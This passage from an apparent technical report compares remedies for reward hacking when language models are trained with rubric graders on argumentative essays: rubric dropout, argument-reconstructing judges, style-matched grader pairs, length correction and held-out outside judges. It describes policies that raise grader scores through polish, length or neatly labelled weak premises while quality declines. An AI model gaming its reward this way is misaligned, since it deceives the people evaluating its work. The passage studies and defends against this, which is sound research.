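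At 8 billion parameters, dropout helped most with criteria that need some reasoning. In science, the outside judge accepted 41.9% of criteria about comparisons at the end of the full-rubric run and 55.9% with dropout. For criteria about limitations, the figures were 52.4% and 64.8%. The acceptance rate for criteria about examples was only four points higher with dropout. At 4 billion parameters, the pattern was much less consistent.

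#### When the argument gets dropped

The rubrics in this experiment had nearly 30 criteria on average. Dropout suits an essay rubric with a single heavy criterion for argument less well, because it adds the most noise to the scores of texts whose lead depends on such a criterion. In the two-essay example, there are ten ways to keep three of the five criteria, and the well-argued essay wins in three. That is better than always losing, but in four of the ten, argument doesn't count. If argument always counts and two of the other four criteria are chosen at random, the well-argued essay wins in three cases out of six. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting certain criteria from dropout but didn't test it.

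One variant tested drops similar criteria together as a block. If three criteria all reward a summary at the start, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, while block dropout removes them half the time. Block dropout improved the outside judge's average score late in training by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain came from the second pair of medical runs at 4 billion parameters; in the first pair, block dropout did 1.1 points worse. Essay rubrics often describe argument in several overlapping criteria, so this method could also remove most of the argument's weight at once.

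### Graders that follow the argument

None of these methods makes the verifier better at following an argument. Having an LLM judge reconstruct the argument before scoring it might. The judge would list the thesis, each reason, the evidence for it, and the objections and replies, quoting a sentence for every item. It would then decide from the list alone whether the conclusion follows.

The list for the plain paragraph on free buses would contain the lost fares, the savings, the two extra buses and the resulting £8 per household, and the judge could check the sums. The list for the polished paragraph would contain a thesis and an appeal to unnamed research. Smooth transitions would get no reward because they wouldn't be on the list.

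A judge that reconstructs arguments could undermine the method by supplying missing reasons, much as the verifiers in the medical experiment often treated something implied as stated. Requiring the judge to quote the text would help. But a policy could also learn to label its premises so clearly that the judge finds a complete argument in a series of weak claims.

Kim and colleagues' reward for discourse structure came close to this design, but it measured how closely a text resembled human writing, not whether its reasons supported its thesis. None of the other training experiments covered here used a judge that reconstructs arguments, so there is no direct evidence that such a judge would improve argumentative essays.

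#### Training on matched pairs

Another approach is to train a grader on pairs of essays that share the same style but differ in reasoning. An editor could take a sound essay and change one figure so that the conclusion no longer follows, leaving the length, headings and vocabulary alone. Suppose a Bradley–Terry grader's score is $r = aq + bf$, where $q$ is the quality of the reasoning and $f$ the amount of polish. The difference between two texts is then

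$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = a(q_w - q_l) + b(f_w - f_l)$$

In a matched pair, $f_w = f_l$, so training on the pair can increase $a$ but provides no signal to reduce $b$. A grader that already overvalues polish would keep doing so. To correct that, the training data also needs pairs in which the better-argued essay is less polished. RM-Bench contains similar pairs, though not of essays, and uses them to test graders rather than train them.

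Ren and colleagues showed that artificial pairs can produce a useful grader, but the texts in their pairs differ in how well they follow instructions, not in the quality of their reasoning. A grader trained on artificial pairs may also learn to recognize the editor's habits instead of the faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from other sources to a Bradley–Terry grader's training data didn't help it guide their policy, although much larger collections have worked elsewhere.

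#### Correcting for length

A grader can also subtract the credit it gives for length. *ODIN* (2024), which Yang, Guo and colleagues list among earlier remedies, separates the part of a reward that depends on length from the rest. This needs no new theory of argument, but it corrects only for the feature the designer has measured. A policy can still raise its reward with headings or rare words, and a strict correction penalizes an essay that needs to be longer to answer an objection. OnlineRubrics and RubricArmor adjust for length only in the final evaluation, so their results don't show what such a correction would do as part of the reward.

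*From General Reward to Targeted Reward* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores a long text on how completely and accurately it answers specific questions, rather than on a general impression. The paper reports a 20% improvement for common open models and better results than with an LLM judge. The method should reward vague padding less, but a text can cover every point accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

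### Judgements kept out of training

Any grader used as a reward can become a target, so the remaining safeguard is a judge whose verdicts are kept out of the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used this way in the dropout experiment, and its grades showed a decline while the verifier's score rose. But it graded answers against rubrics, so it could miss faults that the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges found a loss of quality when they had no rubric, but missed it when they followed one. An outside judge of essays should therefore decide which of two whole texts makes the better case, without being given the training rubric.

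Checks by an outside judge can be affordable because the judge reads only a sample of the answers. In RubricArmor's training runs, each step produced eight answers to each of 128 prompts, or 20,480 answers every 20 steps. If an outside judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the regular grader, checking 1,000 answers every 20 steps would roughly double the cost of grading, while checking 200 would add about a fifth.

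People are slower than a language model but don't share its blind spots. If a reader needs 15 minutes to compare two essays, 200 comparisons take 50 hours. The margin of error is then about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. A developer could use a cheaper model for regular checks and ask people to compare essays at a few points in the training run. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap could help the developer decide when to ask them.

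An outside check has to lead to a decision, such as stopping the run or returning to an earlier version of the policy. Choosing the best of 30 versions by the outside judge's score also favours versions that the judge overrates. This effect is far weaker than when the policy is trained on the score, but a fair final comparison still needs new prompts and preferably a different judge.

### Comparing cost and evidence

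| Remedy | Extra cost | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying, capping or gating form | Almost none | *GDPO*'s conditional rewards, outside essay writing | One noisy argument score decides everything |
| OnlineRubrics | Eight comparisons per prompt at every step | Length-adjusted win rate of 30.4–31.5%, against 28.0% with fixed rubrics | It misses what no answer attempts |
| Chasing the Tail | A pool of strong answers and several revisions per prompt | HealthBench score of 0.351, against 0.300 | It turns matters of taste into requirements |
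| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per prompt | Length-adjusted win rate of 33.6%, against 31.9% for Chasing the Tail | The judge can't confirm subtle faults |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Late science score of 57.4%, against 50.4% | It can drop the argument |
| Judge that reconstructs arguments | A longer judgement for every text | None from training on essays | It supplies missing reasons |
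| Pairs matched in style | New pairs and a newly trained grader | Ren and colleagues' pairs, which vary requirements | The grader learns the editor's habits |
| Outside judge | Depends on the sample | It exposed the decline in the dropout experiment | It detects damage but doesn't repair the reward |

The gains in the table aren't comparable across rows because the policies, prompts and judges differ. RubricArmor makes the only direct comparison, testing its own method against Chasing the Tail. None of the tests of gating, rubric revision or dropout used argumentative essays as its main task.

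A cap on form and an outside judge are the easiest to try first. The cap needs only a change to the reward formula, and the outside judge can show whether the cap helped. Repairing rubrics takes more work, but only once per prompt, whereas OnlineRubrics needs new comparisons throughout training. A judge that reconstructs arguments would probably take the most compute, since it has to write out an analysis of every text the policy produces. It is also the only design in the table that checks directly whether the conclusion follows.
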